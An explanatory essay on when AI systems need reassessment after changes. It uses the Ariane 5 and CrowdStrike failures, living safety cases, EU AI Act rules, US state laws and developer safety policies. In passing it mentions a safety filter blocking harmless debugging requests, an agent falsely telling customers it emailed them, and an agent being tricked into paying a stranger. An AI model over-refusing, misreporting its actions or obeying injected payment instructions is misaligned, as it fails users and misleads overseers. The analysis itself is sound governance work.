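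Part of the software aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight. This let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

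The failure took less than three seconds:

1. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times faster than Ariane 4's, so a value in the alignment software grew much larger than it ever had before.
2. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the conversion failed.
3. The reserve unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.
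4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason and sent the main computer a diagnostic code.
5. The main computer processed the code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Shutting down made sense after a random hardware fault, because the other unit would normally keep working, but it did not help against a design error that both units shared.

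The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable whose conversion failed, this was true on Ariane 4. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the belief against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

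### The test that left out the real unit

The unit went through rigorous tests on its own, but none used Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers also simulated many complete flights, but with a software model in place of the real units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, arguing that the unit had already qualified by itself, that their equipment could not produce precise enough test signals, and that only a model could simulate the unit's failures.

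The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found these arguments technically valid but the decision risky, because a system test should also show that the parts work together in the new application. The board would have preferred a less precise test with the real unit. After the accident, simulations with the unit's software and the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

An unchanged part can fail because the system around it has changed. The old test results were still correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's inputs lay outside the range they covered.

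Suppose the retailer opens a shop in Sweden without changing its refund tool, which requires human approval for any amount above 100. A lamp there costs 390 kronor, or about €35, so the tool would send nearly every refund to an employee. An end-to-end test would miss this if it replaced the refund tool with a simulation that always reported success.

### CrowdStrike: an update that did not count as code

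CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New releases of the program contained code and AI models, and went through extensive testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between releases, the company sent out files with patterns for recognising new attack techniques. It described these files as "configuration data" and said they were "not code".

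In February 2024, a new release added a template for detecting attacks that misuse communication between Windows programs. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The mismatch got through every check:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the program | No step compared the number of inputs defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All of them accepted any value in the 21st field |
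| Stress test | Its test file was written to match any value |
| First files in real use | They also accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Content Validator, which checked each file before release | It assumed that the program would supply 21 inputs |

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out the first file that required a specific value in the 21st field. The program looked for a 21st input, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike did not yet release such files in stages, so the fault spread widely before anyone could stop it. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the fault affected about 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $5 billion in damage. CrowdStrike had a fix within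 hours, but people had to restart many machines by hand.

CrowdStrike then changed its build tools to compare the two input counts, and its program to check the length of the list before reading from it. Automated tests now try a specific value in each field, and the company tests every new file instead of relying on tests of the first one. It releases files to successively larger groups, pausing after each to collect measurements, and customers can choose when and where to install them. The length check alone would have prevented the crash, while staged release would have limited the number of machines affected.

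The CrowdStrike file contained no new code, but it made existing code do something that nobody had tested. A change's risk therefore depends on what it can make the system do, whatever the company calls it. Prompts, routing rules and default settings can have the same effect in an AI product, as xAI found when an update added old instructions to Grok's prompt. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the CrowdStrike crash as a reason to examine how AI companies distribute updates.

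The retailer could make the same mistake if its refund tool had an optional currency field that the agent left blank in all 500 test conversations. One new sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to fill in the currency would then put an untested part of the tool into use.

### How far the comparison holds

Neither failure involved a language model, and the methods that would have prevented them transfer only in part:

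| Point of comparison | What transfers | What needs statistics | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Limits on tools and forbidden actions | Judgements, such as which complaints deserve a refund | Tracing a behaviour to particular weights |
| Repeatable behaviour | Exact tests of ordinary code | Comparisons over many runs | Approval after one successful run |
| Known input range | Checks on the arguments of tool calls | Samples of real conversations | A complete list of what customers may write |
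| Control over suppliers | Fixed versions of installed software | Outside tests for unannounced changes | Freezing a hosted service without the provider's help |
| Frequency of change | Impact analysis, if software does most of it | Monitoring of live results | Full recertification after every edit |
| Cost of failure | More evidence where the harm could be greater | Limits on moderately rare failures | Showing extremely low failure rates by testing alone |

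In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that aircraft and nuclear engineers work from precise specifications, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. But Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft failures to poor safety requirements rather than to software that failed to meet them. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system, for example, the requirements did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

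Shaw retells an older example from a chemical plant, where the computer was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. The plant's engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the term meant settings such as valve positions. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. An agent can misinterpret the retailer's instructions in the same way. The retailer can still list the harms it wants to prevent, and is better placed to do so than the model's provider, which doesn't know how each customer will use the model.

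The lack of repeatability is a deeper problem. Shaw cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model, the usual process for developing safety-critical systems. In it, engineers refine requirements into detailed specifications, build the parts and then check each level against its specification. Engineers can make only probabilistic claims about a model's behaviour, so they have to replace many of these checks with a non-inferiority test.

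A specification could have included Ariane 5's trajectory, but it couldn't cover the full range of messages customers might send. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a partial solution from nuclear plants, where protection systems keep pressure and temperature within safe limits without measuring everything that happens in the core. Similarly, code can reject refunds above €100 without predicting what a customer will write or how the model will respond.

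The comparison is weakest on control over suppliers. As Lee and colleagues note, aircraft software stays frozen after certification, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem until the company let them decide when to accept new files. AI providers could likewise let customers decide when to accept changes to routers and safety classifiers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a certificate should specify the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the model, and define which changes require a new evaluation.

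The harm a failure can cause varies much more between AI products than between flight-control systems. Shaw argues for "sufficient correctness", in which the confidence required rises with the possible harm and with the degree of automation, because people are less likely to notice a problem in time. An agent that drafts refunds for an employee to review needs less evidence than one that pays them itself. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that plausible output can't replace assurance where the acceptable failure rate is effectively zero. Showing a failure rate below one in a million by testing alone would take about three million runs without a failure.

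### Whether AI needs more safety engineering

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers should build systems that use untrusted models safely, rather than try to make the models trustworthy. They would surround the model with independent checks and divide the system so that no single fault can cause an accident. This approach works well for checking refund limits and email recipients. They concede that it is harder to apply to general-purpose agents, where the correct result is difficult to specify and the checker may need to be another AI.

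Much of the debate concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft did not crash. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. They also expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering, including formal proofs, to be hard to apply to large models.

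Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who report this criticism, reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence about risks. They agree that a badly made one can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

The Ariane 5 failure gives the critics some support. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board praised the completeness of the project's documents, and the partners had reasons for leaving three variables unprotected. One of those reasons was wrong, and reviewers at several levels missed the error. The board therefore told future reviewers to examine the substance of an argument instead of just confirming that somebody had done the checks.

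Critics also object to the time that safety engineering takes. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence systems, warns that recertifying a system from scratch after every patch cannot keep up with weekly updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also notes that leaving a system alone may be riskier than updating it, for instance when somebody has found a critical flaw. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) acknowledges that many people think traditional assurance is expensive and slows innovation, but proposes building assurance step by step as the system develops.

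CrowdStrike had a good reason to release its files quickly, since they protected customers against new attacks. But even an urgent change can go through a short trial first. The faulty file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant activity, so a short trial on even a few hundred machines would probably have exposed it.

If the retailer's agent starts sending customers' addresses to strangers, the retailer can switch off the email tool at once and test the repair before switching it back on. Removing an ability usually needs less evidence than adding one, but it still needs a quick check because the agent might keep telling customers that it has emailed them.

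### Safety cases that change with the system

Keeping a safety case current is a possible compromise between full recertification and hoping that old results still apply. Researchers have worked on this since before the current generation of AI. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed automatically highlighting some of the evidence that a change might invalidate. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes a later algorithm, GSN-IA, which starts from a record of what changed in the system. It follows links from the changed parts to the safety case and marks each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". For the retailer's new Swedish shop, the result might be:

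| Claim | Existing evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays no refund above €100 without approval | Tests of the refund tool with amounts in euros | Revise: the claim needs a limit in kronor |
| The agent refunds the right order | 500 past conversations, none in Swedish | Recheck with Swedish customers |
| Order lookup returns the correct order | Tests with eight-digit order numbers | Recheck if Swedish order numbers differ |
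| Emails go only to the address on the order | Tests of the email tool's recipient check | Reuse |

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds an estimate of the cost of replacing the evidence for each reopened claim. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) would make an AI coding agent's permissions depend on the current state of the evidence. For example, an agent might be allowed to propose a change to the refund tool, but not to release it while the evidence for the €100 limit was out of date.

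Lee and colleagues provide a template for AI systems that change continually. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim with a change-control procedure, a comparison with the previous version, live safety measurements that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the update.

The comparison is the weak point because it requires only finding no statistically significant decline. Another of their templates uses a non-inferiority margin, which would work better here. Their case study used that template to compare an AI-assisted evaluation of government tenders with a human one, so it doesn't show how well the template for updates works.

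Zacchi (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attaches live measurements to individual claims in a safety argument and recalculates confidence in the whole argument as results arrive. Zacchi demonstrated the method on a simulated system for detecting construction cones. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes a simpler method for agents that companies build themselves. The developer lists all of an agent's dependencies and the minimum conditions for using it, such as access to its data and a correct output format. Software checks these conditions regularly and after relevant changes. The checks can catch a broken connection early, but they aren't meant to prove that the agent's answers are correct.

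Automation also creates new ways for a safety case to go wrong. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI tools may select or summarise the evidence about an AI system, so a mistake by the tool could leave outdated results in the argument. Automatic analysis can miss links that nobody has recorded. An algorithm such as GSN-IA could have marked the inertial unit's old test results "reuse", because the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

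## When laws and company policies require a new assessment

Most AI laws require an assessment when a company first releases a product. Whether a new tool, route or inference engine requires another depends partly on what the law regulates. A rule that covers the complete system can require a new assessment even if the weights stay the same, while a rule that covers only the model may not apply to changes in the surrounding software.

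### What the EU counts as a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change after release is substantial if it meets two conditions:

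1. It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The definition refers to the AI system and doesn't mention weights, so a change to a prompt or a tool can qualify. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, lists changes that may alter a system's risks, including external tools, agent scaffolding (the harness), system prompts that unlock new abilities, and different safety filters or thresholds.

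The Act's recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, use slightly broader wording. The European Commission's *Recital 128* calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. On that reading, moving a hiring tool to another inference engine might require a new assessment before anyone had shown that the tool behaved differently. The article itself applies when compliance "is affected", which the provider can establish only by testing.

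The first condition lets a provider plan ahead, much as the FDA's change control plans do for medical devices. If the original assessment of a hiring tool covered future engine updates and the tests they must pass, such an update would not be a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* explicitly exempts systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE says the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

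CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the modification doesn't affect. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The exceptions include some biometric systems.

### When the EU rules start to apply

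The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Recital 177* describes a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 could therefore run for years without a conformity assessment, until a single significant change brought in all the requirements at once. This gives its provider a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change.

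The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox's list of high-risk areas in the Act includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not customer service. The ability to act does not by itself make a system high-risk either. The European Commission explains that AI agents are not a separate category and that the ordinary rules for systems and models apply to them. The retailer could therefore raise its €100 refund limit to €10,000 without a new conformity assessment. If it used the agent to assess which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the agent would probably become high-risk, and the retailer would legally be its provider.

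### Who has to repeat the assessment

A company that modifies somebody else's system can become responsible for it. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it for internal promotions, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the changes weren't foreseen in the original assessment. The retailer would then become the provider and have to carry out the new assessment.

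The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the retailer enough technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing where relevant. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

The provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply its model and tools. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and the Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The agreement could require a tool's owner to announce a new default before it takes effect. The parties would have to add that requirement themselves because, as CERRE observes, the Act contains little about how companies should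 notify each other of modifications.

### Settings, connected systems and staged releases

CERRE varies the hiring example to show how hard it is to decide which changes require a new assessment. In one version, the personnel department lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page. No code or training data changes, but different people get interviews. In another, the vendor replaces the tool's language model with a newer one, which significantly changes its accuracy. The answer in both cases depends heavily on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later work by defining that assessment's scope broadly at the start.

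The rule is also poorly suited to systems that use each other's outputs. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of an operation, and its score influences the advice on anaesthesia and the thresholds for alarms on the ward. Its vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the ward system, which nobody has changed, may miss patients whose condition is getting worse.

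Ariane 5's unchanged inertial unit posed the same problem, but here the four systems also have different owners. The Act doesn't make clear which system, if any, has undergone the modification, or which vendor should respond.

If a vendor stages a release by sending 5% of job applications to a new version of its hiring tool, CERRE thinks this might count as either research on the new version or deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, the vendor might need a new conformity assessment before the trial meant to show whether the version works. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It offers a separate route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, which requires a registered plan, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved.

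In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that count as substantial and changes that do not, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra safety duties on companies that provide the most capable ones. Companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers models rather than AI systems, but companies that follow it should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when the model answers.

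The chapter sets out two levels of reassessment. Companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. These can be based on time, training, user access, computing power or "affordances", meaning what the model can do through its surroundings, such as its tools. Companies must carry out a full assessment before release and again under certain later conditions, but they need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

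According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company submits a safety report on its model before release and updates it as risks evolve. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for considering the risks acceptable no longer holds. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power per answer and a material change in how other systems use the model. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

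A developer that connects its own assistant to bank accounts may have to reopen its safety report even though it hasn't retrained the model. If the retailer makes the same connection, the Code doesn't require the retailer to do anything, and the developer may never learn about the connection.

The company must also review its general safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, its safeguards are likely to become materially less effective. A serving change that weakened refusals could therefore both undermine the report on one model and cast doubt on the company's methods.

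Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Omnibus confirms that such codes grant no legal presumption of conformity.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is large enough to require a new report.

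This largely lets the companies covered by the law decide what triggers a new assessment. Because the duty applies to the model, a developer could reasonably argue that a new tool or router modifies the product rather than the model. That argument would be harder to make for a heavily quantized copy, because its weights are different. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach to new and substantially modified models.

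Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, regardless of how anyone classifies their changes. Auditors could find that many small changes have added up to a large one, if they examine the system as users receive it. An annual audit would come too late for a fault like Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, which was over within about six weeks.

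### What company policies add

The three leading American developers have published policies for assessing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. In the 2025 versions, the triggers differ in how much they cover beyond the weights:

| Policy | What leads to a new assessment | Does it reach beyond the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model | Yes, if the change means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply |
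| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A new frontier model, or a later version with a meaningful new capability or materially better performance | Partly; its tests give models scaffolding, but the trigger is the model's capability |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Four times the effective training compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out abilities | Partly; better scaffolding can count towards the six months |

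OpenAI's policy comes closest to treating the deployed system as the thing to assess. Its examples of a significant change include major new features and letting customers fine-tune a model. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, which cover a model's abilities together with its safeguards.

All three policies concern catastrophic risks, so none would require a new assessment because an agent had started refunding the wrong lamp. They also focus mainly on gains in capability. A faulty engine update usually makes a model less capable, so it would not trigger a new assessment even if it also weakened refusals, unless the company separately checked its safeguards.

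System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, don't always describe the configuration that users receive. OpenAI warned in its card for o1 (2024) that results for the production version could vary slightly with the final parameters, the system prompt and other factors. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4 (2025) from different stages of training, including some trained only to be helpful rather than also to refuse harmful requests.

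Testing a model without its usual refusals is a sensible way to find out the worst it could do. The result remains useful after a safety filter changes because it never depended on the filter. But such a change can make tests of the safeguards themselves out of date. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's classifiers three weeks after launch, so the launch results for its cybersecurity safeguards no longer described the product exactly.

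### A payment tool and lower numerical precision

Consider two changes to a product that already has an assessment. In the first, an agent gets a tool for making payments. In the second, the provider serves the same model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers to save money. For the high-risk rules, suppose that the agent screens job applicants and that the new tool pays their travel expenses. The likely results are as follows:

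| Rule | Payment tool | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, hiring agent | Probably a new assessment, unless the provider had planned for the tool | A new assessment only if compliance suffers, for example through lower accuracy |
| EU high-risk rules, refund agent | None | None |
| EU Code, if the model's developer makes the change | A brief evaluation if new tools are a trigger point; a new report if the risk changes materially | A new report only if behaviour or safeguards change materially |
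| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably none | A new report if the developer considers the modification substantial |
| SB 315 | None before the next annual audit | None before the next annual audit |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Probably none, unless safeguards weaken |

The payment tool is the easier case under EU law because its new risks are obvious. Someone could trick the hiring agent into paying a stranger, and the original tests of how it ranked applicants would not detect that risk. The provider would need new evidence on security and human oversight, but could keep its ranking results if the tool left the ranking unchanged.

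When a provider lowers a model's precision, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the change affected compliance or safety. The provider can't know that without running many of the tests that the assessment would include. If it checks only accuracy, it may miss a loss of refusals like the one Kadadekar found in some quantized copies.

None of these rules requires the retailer to test either change to the refund agent, even though the first change lets software spend the retailer's money. The retailer would have to rely on its own change control, which its general liability to customers gives it an incentive to use.

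### How wide the triggers should be

The main argument for wider triggers comes from past faults. Anthropic's compiler bug, the old instructions in Grok's prompt and GitHub's changed default all altered what users or agents got without any retraining, so a law that required reassessment only for new models would not have covered them. Narrow triggers also give companies a reason to split a large change into small ones. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work.

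CERRE otherwise wants routine changes to stay outside the rule. AI companies update their products constantly, and if each improvement could trigger more paperwork, some would leave known weaknesses unfixed. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the analysis appeared, and all three would benefit from a narrow rule, although CERRE states that its work is independent. CERRE's concern is still reasonable, because a company that changes its system prompt twice a week could not complete a full conformity assessment each time.

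Security fixes are the most difficult case for a wide trigger. Anthropic proposes to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. If the law required a complete assessment first, attackers could keep using the weakness in the meantime. But a new filter can also do damage, as Fable 5's did when it blocked harmless debugging requests more often. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards, which shows that outsiders can examine a changed filter within weeks. However, Anthropic had suspended the model for most of that time, so this doesn't show that testing can keep up with fixes to a running service.

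A third objection is that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A fixed number, such as a two-point fall in accuracy, would be predictable, but it would suit some systems badly and could become outdated. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, offers a more practical test. According to CERRE, the test is whether an update introduces new ways to attack a product, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Adding a payment tool would meet at least the first two criteria. A patch that only closes a security hole would normally meet neither, so the provider could release it immediately.

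Much of the disagreement would disappear if the law, like the retailer's change control, required a short test after every change and a full assessment only after a bad result or a new permission. Companies could release an urgent fix first and run the short test within days. The EU Code's lighter-touch evaluations are similar, but they apply only to the most capable models, and companies choose the trigger points themselves.
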